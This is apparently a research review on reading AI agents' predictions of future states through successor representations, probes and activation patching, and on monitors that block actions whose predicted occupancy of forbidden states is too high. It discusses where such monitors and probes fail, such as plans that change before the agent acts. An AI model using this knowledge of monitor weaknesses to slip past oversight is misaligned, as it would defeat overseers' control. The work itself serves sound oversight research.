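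Lawyers distinguish direct intent, which requires wanting the result, from indirect intent, which also covers nearly certain side effects. Ward and colleagues define only direct intent. They cite Hal Ashton's criteria for intent in algorithms, under which a person who blows up a plane to collect the insurance indirectly intends the deaths. By that standard, a robot that was almost sure it would break the vase indirectly intended to break it, even if it didn't want to. Unweighted successor predictions are the right evidence of indirect intent because they show whether the robot foresaw the damage.

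### Measuring goal-directedness

Intention can be a matter of degree. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal. For each level of success at the goal, the method considers the most random agent that achieves that level, then chooses whichever of these agents best predicts the real one. The score is the average log-probability of the real agent's actions under this best prediction, minus their average log-probability under random guessing. If a mouse goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time and away from it 20% of the time, the best prediction scores −0.50 and guessing scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

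In the original building, both robots score 0.69 for the goal of visiting the Vase room, because both always go there. If the lobby is present on half of all days and the robots can see whether it is there, the plain robot visits the Vase room half the time and scores 0, while the vase-seeking robot still scores 0.69.

The score is always zero for outcomes the agent can't influence, so it excludes many accidental outcomes. But it doesn't distinguish goals from the steps towards them. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a distant outcome only through certain intermediate ones, it is at least as goal-directed towards those as towards the distant one. This could help an overseer, because an agent's plan for next week should already show in what it steers towards tomorrow.

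Their experiments had the same ambiguity as the four rooms. When a grid world had several goal squares, an optimal agent went to the nearest ones, and a goal that included only those squares fitted its behaviour better than its actual goal did. The score also depends on the situations the agent meets and on the outcomes the observer thinks to measure, so a low score doesn't show that an agent has no goals.

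*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a related measure, the intention quotient, which runs from 0 for a policy that avoids an outcome as well as possible to 1 for one that achieves it as well as possible. Both robots have a quotient of 1 for the Vase room. When a recorded run gives too little evidence, the method adds counterfactual runs. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023), which introduced this approach, gives a traffic example with counterfactuals in which the car drives more slowly or the pedestrian is visible earlier. For the robots, a suitable counterfactual would be a run with a lobby, and the plain robot's quotient would then fall to 0.

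*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a model's internal states. This seems a fair criticism of any single score, since the score depends heavily on which outcomes and situations are chosen. It applies less to the lengthened route, because observers can agree on whether the robot changes doors even if they disagree about what to call the disposition behind it.

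### Expected outcomes as evidence of intention

Yau and colleagues describe their belief maps as showing "intended outcomes". This is partly right, because the map for the chosen action shows the future the agent preferred to the others. But the plain robot's map also includes 0.9 visits to the Vase room, and its Q-value would be the same without them.

An expected visit is still some evidence of intention. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a robot is vase-seeking. A vase-seeking robot always passes the vase, and a plain one does so half the time, so seeing the Vase room in the robot's row raises the probability to about 18%. If only one of ten equally short routes passed the vase, the probability would rise to 53%. Watching the same robot again adds little, because a trained robot usually breaks a tie the same way every time. With the lobby in place, a plain robot that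 knows the layout and acts optimally never passes the vase, so a single run past it is nearly conclusive evidence that the robot is vase-seeking.

An agent can also expect the opposite of what it intends. Ward and colleagues describe a robot surgeon that operates on a patient who will probably die in surgery but will certainly die without it. If the chance of survival is 10%, the surgeon predicts a 90% chance of death, even though it operates to save the patient.

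*SR-Reward* (Azad, Padar and colleagues, 2025) does treat frequent visits as a sign of what is worth doing. The method learns successor features from an expert's demonstrations and uses the length of the successor feature vector as a reward for a new agent. It also lowers the reward for states and actions that differ slightly from the demonstrated ones. On simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way were competitive with agents that had the true rewards. This works because the new agent only has to do what the expert did. If the expert were the plain robot, the method would probably favour the vase route simply because the expert had never used the Corridor.

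To decide which outcomes to test, an overseer can compare the rows for the chosen action and the best alternative, as Yau and colleagues did with their maps in Taxi. For the surgeon, operating raises the chance of survival from 0 to 10%, so survival stands out even though death remains more likely. For the plain robot, the Vase room stands out and Goal doesn't, so the overseer would test the vase first and would learn from the lobby that the robot doesn't care about it.

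## Anticipated states inside game-playing networks

An overseer can compare the states an agent predicts for two actions only if the agent predicts states at all. Most reinforcement learners learn from reward alone and have no component that does this. Their Q-values don't show which states they expect to reach, but their internal activations might. Researchers have looked for such predictions mainly in networks that play games, where it is easy to check whether a prediction came true.

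### Reading a prediction with a probe

A probe is a small model that predicts one quantity from a network's activations. To train one, an experimenter runs the agent, records its activations g, and labels each record with something that happened later, such as whether the robot entered the Vase room. A linear probe learns a list of weights w_k for each possible answer k, computes the scores w_k·g, and picks the answer with the highest score.

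A probe can correctly predict a future state from a network's activations even if the network itself hasn't predicted it. The activations also describe the present state, and the probe may compute the future state from that. Experimenters therefore use simple probes and compare them with similar probes trained on the raw observation or on an untrained network's activations. If the probe does much better on the trained network, training has made the future state easier to decode.

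In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) probed an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent learned from reward over 250 million steps, without a model of the game. Its network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the board. Before each move, it runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick.

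The probes had to answer two questions about every square:

- Will the agent step onto this square again and, if so, from which direction will it come next time?
- Will the agent push a box off this square and, if so, in which direction will the next push go?

Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. Because "never" is right for most squares, a probe could be highly accurate by always giving that answer. Bush and colleagues instead used F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both false alarms and missed cases. Averaged over the five answers, their published scores are:

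| Input to the probe | Agent's steps, one square | Agent's steps, 3 × 3 patch | Box pushes, one square | Box pushes, 3 × 3 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Raw observation | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is a weak comparison because the contents of a single square give no information about the boxes and walls around it. The 3 × 3 baseline is fairer, and the network's activations still outperform it by a wide margin.

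*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) set a harder baseline by giving a larger neural network the whole board and the agent's current action. For an agent of the same type as Bush and colleagues', adding the agent's activations improved predictions of its next five actions only moderately. For MuZero, an agent that plans by explicit simulation, adding its plan raised accuracy from 40% to 87%. A strong enough predictor can apparently work out much of a Sokoban agent's future behavior from the board, so the probes mainly show that the agent's network has already computed some of it.

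Chung and colleagues also marked a random empty square and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The activations didn't improve these predictions at all, perhaps because the mark had no effect on reward and the agent ignored it. If so, this method might also miss side effects that don't affect reward, such as a broken vase. But Bush and colleagues could predict visits to ordinary squares, most of which carry no reward either. The results probably differ because a one-square probe reads the activations at the square in question, whereas the other predictor had to find the marked square and connect it with the activations there.

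### Plans that change before the agent moves

The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes grow from tick to tick, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In one level, the first plan took a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box. After a few more ticks, the plan switched to a longer route. When the experimenters made the agent stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks.

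The abandoned routes look more like the agent's own mistaken expectations, because a probe that simply worked out the future from the board should not show routes the agent never takes. They resemble the mistaken expectation of going bust in the Blackjack belief map. Because the agent can abandon a route, an overseer who reads its plan too early may see one it is about to drop.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a similar network on harder levels. After the first few steps of a level, their probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. The agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. At the start of such a circle, the F1 score for box moves was 0.51, compared with 0.68 at similar moments elsewhere. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start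 of a level removed about 75% of the early circles. The agent seems to have learned to circle while it plans, so circling may be a sign to an overseer that the plan isn't ready to read.

### Writing a route into the network

As with brain recordings, decoding information from a network can't show that the network uses it, but in a network experimenters can change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes to match. Bush and colleagues did this by adding a probe's weights w_k to the activations for a square, which pushes the network towards answer k for that square.

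The experimenters built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then wrote "never" onto squares of the short route and a direction onto the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size.

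| Route changed | Layer | Trained probe | Random probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's own path | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent's own path | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Path of a box | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Path of a box | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Path of a box | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights often had a success rate of about 30%, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can steer the agent away from it. The 56.2% for boxes in layer 1 is therefore less impressive than it would seem alone.

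Without extra time to think, the agent failed every level in a third set of 200 because it pushed a box into the entrance of a corridor it still needed. Writing a better plan into the network let the agent solve such levels without the extra time. The effect depended on the layer, and in layer 2, changing the agent's planned path worked well but changing the box's path did no better than random weights.

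On ordinary hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues had less success. Their changes redirected a box as intended in 49% of attempts, or 82.5% if any of the three alternative directions counted. For the agent's own steps, the figures were 7% and 21%, even though the probe predicted those steps fairly well (F1 = 0.72). The changes tended to fail when the new push would have trapped a box. When the experimenters stopped intervening, the agent usually went back to a better plan.

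Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network has 96 channels, each holding one activation per square, and 59 of them store planned paths. For example, a high activation for a square in a "right" channel means that a box or the agent will move right from that square. The weights between channels extend each path one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two routes compete at a square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

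Erasing the stored contents of the 59 path channels at each step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Changing the agent-movement channels directly redirected the agent in 53% of cases, while intervening with the earlier probe did so in 21%. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the path. A probe that predicts well can therefore be a poor tool for steering the agent, so a failed intervention doesn't prove that the network ignores the information.

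### Future moves in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. This network learned by imitating the results of an earlier version's search, so it isn't evidence of what reward alone would produce. They chose about 22,500 difficult puzzles that the network solves and that have a single best line of play. A probe could read the landing square of the network's second move, the one after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

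Researchers used activation patching to test whether the network relied on this information. They ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied the activations for one square into a run on the original board. Patching the later move's landing square in layer 10 had an average effect large enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential unrelated square would have lowered it only to about 37%.

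Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves up to the seventh in the sequence, counting both players' moves. The probes were less accurate for later moves, and the results depended strongly on the type of position. Probes could also read the opponent's replies, although patching didn't clearly show that the network used them.

A prediction can influence the network without determining its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles for which the same network found the right move in an intermediate layer but chose another. A probe could still read the later move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The winning line usually involved a sacrifice, and the network's late layers favoured safer play. When Sandmann and colleagues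 adjusted the activations to counter this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

An overseer relying on the probe here would expect a line of play that the network was about to reject. Patching wouldn't have revealed the mistake either, because the later move did raise the probability of the winning move, though not by enough.

### Subgoals in a model that imitates agents

An overseer sometimes needs to know where an agent is heading more than how it will get there. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained sequence models to predict the next action of agents that visited coloured places in a particular order. The training data contained no rewards or goals, but in a grid world a linear probe could still read which place the agent was heading for. The probe's readings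 improved up to layer 4 of 6, stayed good through the last layer, and became more certain as the agent's movements gave more evidence of its destination.

For each subgoal, Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a small linear controller that changes the activations between two layers. Switching them on in the right order made the model complete longer sequences than it had seen in training, both in the grid world and with a simulated four-legged robot. The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, although the subgoal remained readable up to the last layer, so the layer where a plan is easiest to read may not be a good layer for changing it.

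The model had no reward of its own, so its subgoals were predictions about the agent it was imitating. An overseer of such a model would need to know whether the probe was detecting the model's own goal or that agent's.

### How the readouts differ from a successor representation

For the robot at Start on the vase route, the row of M is 1 for Start, 0.9 for the Vase room, 0 for the Corridor and 8.1 for Goal. Probes like those of Bush and colleagues would instead label Start and the Corridor "never", the Vase room "from Start" and Goal "from the Vase room". They would show the route, which M doesn't give directly, but not when the robot will arrive or how long it will stay. If the robot were going to pass the vase three times, the probes would show only the next visit.

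The missing times don't seem to be stored elsewhere in an easily readable form. Bush and colleagues tried to read which action the agent would take exactly 1, 2 and so on up to 10 steps later, and did only slightly better than with the raw observation. The path channels also don't fade with distance as γ^t does. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network prefers short routes because they connect a box to its target first, not because they have higher activations. Some channels specialise in moves within about ten steps and others in later ones, so an overseer could get a rough idea of the timing.

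Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict only whether the agent would return to a square at all. For any square except the current one, this probability is the first-occupancy value F with γ = 1. It is easier to understand than an entry of M, which can be larger than 1, as Chung and colleagues point out for discounted sums in general.

A probe detects only what the experimenter trains it to detect. An experimenter could train a probe to predict M, by labelling each recorded state with the discounted number of later visits to a square, but none of these studies did. Even then, the experimenter would have to think to test for the vase, or probe every square as Bush and colleagues did.

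Probes also don't show whether the agent pursues what it anticipates. The plain robot and the vase-seeking robot would both plan a route through the Vase room. Changing that route inside the network would show that the robot follows its plan, but not why the plan goes past the vase. Changing the building is more informative. When Bush and colleagues made walls appear across an obvious route, the agent planned another way to get the box to a target, which suggests that it was pursuing the target rather than the route.

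### Small worlds with everything in view

Sokoban and chess are unusually well suited to probes. The whole board is visible, the rules are deterministic, and the networks keep separate activations for each square, so an experimenter knows where to look. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a network of a different design and preliminary evidence in a small version of *Pac-Man*. They leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

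An agent that can't see its whole situation may not even represent its current state. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained agents on sequences of symbols, some chosen by the agent and some at random. In one task, the agent earned a reward if the finished sequence contained an even number of 1s, so it had to track whether the count so far was odd or even. Allchin tested 103 tasks in which, as in this one, no symbol leads from two different states to the same next state. In 86 of them, a probe couldn't recover the current state well enough to pass, although the same kind of network could learn it when trained on the state directly.

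Most of these agents also earned little reward, and successful agents usually did represent their state. But Allchin found a few that earned high reward without representing it, so an overseer can't infer from high reward alone that an agent represents its state.

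## Anticipated states inside language models

A language model is a network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. Unlike the Sokoban networks, it has no activations reserved for each square of a board, so an experimenter doesn't know in advance where to look for a prediction about a place. But many current AI agents run on language models, so reading their predictions would help an overseer a lot.

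### A random walk in the prompt

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) seems to be the only published study that directly compares a language model's activations with M. The researchers gave Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, lists of words that began like "cake, horse, gift, horse" and had it predict each next word. The words came from random walks on a hidden graph with 15 nodes, each named after a random object. The graph had three clusters of five nodes, and two nodes in each cluster had a link to another cluster. Every node had four neighbours. The experiment used 20 walks of 401 words each.

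Predicting the next word requires only the neighbours of the current one, but M also includes expected visits further ahead. For a node in the middle of a cluster, the transition matrix has 0.25 for each of the other four nodes in the cluster and 0 for everything else. With γ = 0.9, that node's row of M adds up to about 6.9 expected visits to its own cluster and 3.1 to the other two. A model that learned M and one that learned only the transitions could therefore be equally accurate, but should have different activations.

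Llama has 8,192 activations per token after each of its 80 layers, and a single concept is usually spread over many of them. Demircan and colleagues separated the concepts with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a list of activations as a weighted sum of learned directions. The training loss combines the error in rebuilding the list with a penalty on large weights, so most weights are zero for any one token. Researchers call these weights latents, or features, and hope that each stands for one concept.

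For comparison, one simple learner acquired M from the same walks by temporal differences, and another counted the transitions. For each node, the researchers found the latent that correlated best with the learner's numbers for that node, and then averaged these correlations:

| Quantity | Best correlation |
|---|---|
| Successor representation | 0.62 |
| Transition matrix | 0.49 |
| Prediction errors of the successor learner | 0.60 |
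| Surprise at the next word, given the transition matrix | 0.18 |

The researchers then switched off the latent that best matched the successor learner's errors, and Llama's accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%. The highest possible accuracy is 25%, because the walk is equally likely to go to any of four neighbours. Guessing at random among all 15 nodes would be right about 7% of the time.

This is an early result, and the selection of latents makes the correlations look stronger than they are. Each node had up to 8,192 candidate latents. Even if they were all independent noise, the best one would have a correlation of about 0.19 over 401 words. The chance level is probably higher for M, because its entries change slowly while the walk stays in one cluster. Demircan and colleagues selected latents the same way for M and the transition matrix, so the gap between 0.62 and 0.49 is more informative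 than either number. A second method, which compares whole sets of activations without selecting any, also favoured M.

But the comparison included only M and the transition matrix. A latent that only marked the current cluster would also match M better than the transition matrix. For a node in the middle of a cluster, with γ = 0.9, the latent's correlation would be 0.92 with the column of M and 0.85 with the column of the transition matrix. The activations may therefore reflect the clusters without encoding discounted visits.

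The fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the researchers switched off a latent by replacing Llama's activations with the autoencoder's imperfect copy, which could itself lower accuracy. In two other tasks, which involved rewards, switching off poorly matched latents had little effect, but the researchers describe no such control for the graph task. Even if Llama did learn M, that M predicted where a random walk in the prompt would go, not what Llama itself would do.

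### Maps that models encode but don't use

Demircan and colleagues left replication on different models to others, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the comparison with M. Several groups have used similar walks, though. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) describes walks on grids and rings of unrelated words. With a long enough prompt, the layout of the words' activations comes to match the grid or ring. This is weaker evidence than a match with M, because any representation that puts neighbours close together would produce much the same layout.

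Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found the same arrangement in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models and then tested whether the models could use it. They call a representation deployable in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response there, and inert if a probe can read it but the model doesn't use it.

In one test, the models could reliably continue a walk that was part of their own answer. When the same walk was in the user's message, they often failed to name the next word in their reply, although their activations matched the grid just as well. In a second test, the prompt added examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two squares below it. On a 4 × 4 grid, the models applied this rule correctly about 40% of the time. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's position, so learning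 the rule wasn't the main difficulty. Leading reasoning models, which write out their thinking first, did better but were still unreliable.

Models do seem to use such maps to continue the walk itself. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from two graphs and found both layouts in the activations at the same time. When they copied activations from a late layer of one run into another, the first run's preference for one of the graphs transferred almost completely. They conclude that one mechanism infers the graph's structure while another, working in parallel, copies whatever followed the current word earlier in the prompt.

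A model can therefore use a map for one purpose and ignore it for another.

### Agents in text grids

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes experiments in which GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, moved through a grid. Before each move, the model received the whole grid as text, wrote out its reasoning and then named a direction. The researchers trained probes on activations from just before and just after the reasoning. One probe decoded the contents of each square, and another decoded the next ten moves.

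| What the probe read | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the squares | 75% | 60% |
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

Reasoning seems to replace a rough picture of the surroundings with information about the next move. For sequences of five or more moves, activations from before the reasoning predicted the moves better than later activations did, but still poorly. The probe got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases and the first seven in 3.8%.

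The model probably anticipates more than these numbers show. After its reasoning, the model is almost certain of its next move, but the probe still gets a third of these moves wrong. Predicting an exact sequence of seven moves is also a very strict test. If the goal is four squares to the right and three down in an open grid, there are 35 equally short routes. Someone who knew the goal and picked one of these routes at random would be right 2.9% of the time. A probe for M could be roughly right about which squares the agent will visit and still get the sequence wrong.

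The decoded maps explained some of the agent's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map the probe read from the activations. These mistakes resemble those of the robot that didn't know about the locked door. However, two of the four moves are often equally good in an open grid, so some of these moves must have matched the map by chance.

The agent also tended to move towards keys it didn't need. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. In another grid with a useless key, 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Lengthening the route with the key, like adding lobbies on the way to the vase, would show how strong this tendency is.

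### When beliefs and actions disagree

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, put the same model in a single 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door. They used probes to estimate which state the model believed it was in, and inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much it valued each state. The belief-action gap is the value that the model loses by choosing action a instead of the best action under its own beliefs:

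gap = max_b E[g(s_b)] − E[g(s_a)]

Here g is the estimated value, s_a and s_b are the states that actions a and b lead to, and E averages over the states the model might believe it is in.

When Okcu and colleagues forced the model to answer without reasoning, the average gap was 0.467. After reasoning, it was 0.268, so the model's actions had become more consistent with its beliefs. But the beliefs themselves became less precise and harder to read. For states that weren't in the probe's training data, the probe's accuracy at locating the agent fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. The exact size of the gap deserves little weight, because the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing.

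Direct questions gave clearer evidence that the model doesn't always act on information it can report correctly. In three cases, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked a direction and still chose that direction. Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to pick a move. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling about halfway through the reasoning. Only 14 of 682 such changes came with a change in whether the model answered questions about its situation correctly, so corrected mistakes about its situation explain very few of them.

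Editing the reasoning text strongly affected the model's choice. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to it if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7. Even when that probability was above 0.95, the model switched 62.5% of the time. Editing activations was much less effective. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision worked in at most 20.8% of cases.

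As with the Sokoban agents, these failures don't prove that the model ignores the activations. For now, though, the written reasoning gives an overseer more control over this agent than its activations do. But when the text stated a choice, the model had usually settled on it hundreds of tokens earlier, so interrupting the model and asking for its answer would reveal the next move sooner.

### The next paragraph and the next rhyme

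Researchers have also looked for plans in ordinary writing. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to read the next paragraph from a model's activations at the paragraph break before it. They trained a linear map from the activations of Llama 3.2 3B to a numerical summary of the coming paragraph, and a separate network turned that summary back into text. In 76% of cases, the result was at least on a related subject, compared with 4% for text written without any context. On a measure of overall similarity, the method did about as well as giving a model the first five tokens of the paragraph and having it generate the rest.

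Outlines of whole documents were much harder to decode. The decoded outlines usually had roughly the right subject but shared even basic details with the real outline only 24% of the time. In a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, the next paragraph's topic could barely be decoded until the paragraph break. Pochinkov and colleagues leave open how much the models use the information the decoders found. The prompts described what the model should write about, so a decoder could get the subject from a representation of the prompt without decoding a plan.

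Rhyme makes it easier to test whether a model uses its plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models write the second line of a rhyming couplet and trained probes to predict its last word from the activations at the line break. The probes worked well for the largest models in three families, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet that had a different rhyme. This made Gemma 3 27B produce the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, but had almost no effect on any of the other models, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

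The other models seem to get the rhyme from the last word of the first line, since changing the activations for that word changed the rhyme. The information at the line break therefore had no effect on the rhyme in these models, even though it correctly predicted how the next line would end.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter test for planning. To pass, a latent must point to a later word, and suppressing it early must change the next word, change at least one word in between and remove the later word. Earlier work had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) chose "rabbit" as a rhyme before starting the line. Given the same couplet, the small model Gemma 2 2B ended its line with "habit", but no latent passed the test. The latents for "habit" affected the output only when the model reached that word.

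In programming tasks, the same small model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. For example, while writing code to sort pairs of values by the second one, it added a comma because it was going to specify the second value later. When the researchers suppressed the latent for that later part, the model closed the bracket instead. Whether a language model plans therefore depends on the task and even on the particular word. One successful test doesn't show that the other predictions readable inside the model affect what it writes.

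### Reading a future the model rejects

Comparing an agent's chosen action with its best alternative requires reading a future that the agent rejects. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tried this with Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google.

Sion distinguishes prospective content, computation and causal guidance. Content means that the activations contain information about possible later states. Computation means that the model constructs or updates this information while deciding, and causal guidance means that the information affects the choice. The distinction is useful because an agent with a stored M can have content that guides its choices without simulating any future when it chooses.

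In Sion's experiments, the prompt listed the links in a small graph and the rewards at the ends, and the model answered A or B to choose one of two branches. A probe used the activations just before the answer to predict which of six candidates was the second state on the rejected branch. Worlds with different rejected branches were paired, and the probe had to be right in both for the pair to count as correct. On 293 pairs, the probe scored 0.020, no better than guessing. A baseline that used only seven features of the text and the model's choice scored 0.195.

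The problem was the probe. It matched the activations against fixed, out-of-context representations of the state names, and it couldn't identify even the states on the chosen branch that the prompt mentioned explicitly. Sion then used the activations from where the model had read each name instead. The best version of this raised the score on development data to about 0.69.

But the new probe could get the right answer without detecting anything about the rejected future. The second step had only two states, one on each branch, so identifying the chosen one also revealed the other. A control that used this process of elimination scored 0.818. Similarly, a probe that detects that the robot is about to enter the Vase room can identify the Corridor as the room the robot will skip, even if the robot never considered it.

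The prompt can also reveal the answer more directly. Sion first planned to ask for the final state of the rejected branch. In all 300 pilot worlds, this state had the lowest reward in the prompt, so a probe could have found it by comparing numbers. A sufficiently powerful probe could also find states in the middle of a branch by starting at the lowest reward and following the list of links backwards.

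Sion therefore designed new pairs of worlds in which the rejected branch split into two paths. One path led to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the second world swapped them. In the most controlled version, the model's choice and its activations for the relevant state names were exactly the same in both worlds. A probe that used only these would have to give the same answer twice, so it would be right exactly half the time. The results for new worlds were:

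| What the probe had to identify | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| First state on the chosen branch | 0.886 | 0.083 |
| Continuation of the chosen branch | 0.756 | 0.5 |
| Continuation of the rejected branch | 0.521 | 0.5 |

The last result could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). When the prompt gave the swapped links earlier, so that the activations for the state names could reflect them, accuracy on the rejected branch rose to 0.703.

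The model may keep less information about a future it rejects. But Sion noticed this difference only after seeing the results, and the tests for the two branches weren't fully comparable. A different probe might also succeed where this one failed. None of the experiments tested computation or causal guidance, so even a high score would have shown only content. The controls are probably the most useful part for an overseer. A probe for rejected outcomes should have to predict them better than a reader who knows the prompt and the model's choice but can't see its activations.

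### What counts as a state?

In most of these experiments, the researchers could list every state. The grid that Okcu and colleagues used has 142 states, so its M would have 20,164 entries. For an agent fixing a fault in a large program, a complete description of the state would include every file, every other running program and everything the model has read and written so far. Nobody can list all the possible states in advance.

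Using the text so far as the state doesn't help much. The text only grows, so the agent never returns to the same state, and each entry of M is the discounted probability of one exact text. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, which allows roughly 69 billion two-token continuations. Two texts in which the agent deletes the same file would also count as unrelated states.

An overseer could instead pick a few events, such as deleting a file or sending an email, and treat them as features. The resulting successor features would, as usual, omit any event nobody thought of. Grouping situations by events can also break the Markov property. Whether the agent deletes a file may depend on an instruction much earlier in the text, which the grouping ignores.

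The policy is also hard to define, because a language model behaves differently with different prompts. If a robot runs on a language model, telling it to avoid the vase changes its row for Start, even though the building and the network stay the same. One could treat the prompt as a label for a policy, like z in an FB representation, but would then have to learn predictions for a huge range of prompts. The policy can also change during a task, because the model's reasoning affects what it does next. Before the model reasons, a row of M has to average over everything the model might write.

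Even the length of a step is unclear in a language model. In the experiments by Okcu and colleagues, the model typically settled on a move 523 tokens before stating it in its reasoning. With γ = 0.99, the stated move would have a weight of 0.005 if each token is a step, but 0.99 if each move is a step.

An overseer can avoid some of these problems by running the model many times on the same prompt and counting how often a few chosen events happen. This gives the overseer's estimate of how likely those events are, which may differ from the model's own prediction.

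## Using occupancy predictions to monitor and constrain agents

An overseer who can estimate where an agent will go, from the agent's own predictions or from test runs, can act on that estimate before the agent gets there. The overseer can check each action just before the agent takes it, or build limits on occupancy into the agent's training.

### Checking each action

The overseer gives the monitor a set X of forbidden states, such as the Vase room, or a feature that marks them. Before each move, the monitor looks up the predicted occupancy of X for every available action. If the prediction for the agent's preferred action is below a threshold, the agent takes that action. Otherwise the monitor switches the agent to the best action below the threshold, stops it, or asks a person.

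For the robot at Start with γ = 0.9, the readings are 0.9 for the Vase room door and 0 for the Corridor door, so a threshold of 0.1 blocks the Vase room door and the robot takes the Corridor. Inside the Vase room, every reading is at least 1 because occupancy includes the current step. The monitor has to subtract this 1 there, or it will block even the action that takes the robot out of the room.

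Each occupancy prediction assumes that the agent will follow one policy after its first action. The robot whose only known policy was to stand still, but which chose a new action at every step, had a predicted occupancy of 0 at Goal when it left Start, yet it went to Goal. A monitor guarding Goal would have let it into the Corridor and caught it at the next door. Repeating the check at every step therefore helps, as long as the agent can still turn back.

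### What a low reading guarantees

Let p be the probability that the agent enters X within the next H steps. A run that enters X at step t adds at least γ^t to the expected occupancy, and γ^t is at least γ^H if t is no larger than H. All other runs add zero or more. Therefore M(s, X) ≥ pγ^H, which gives

p ≤ M(s, X)/γ^H

For a reading of 0.001, the highest possible values of p are:

| γ | Within 10 steps | Within 100 steps | Within 500 steps |
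|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.29% | no limit | no limit |
| 0.99 | 0.11% | 0.27% | 15% |
| 0.999 | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.16% |

With γ = 0.9 and H = 100, the formula gives about 38, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The monitor needs a discount factor that suits the period the overseer cares about.

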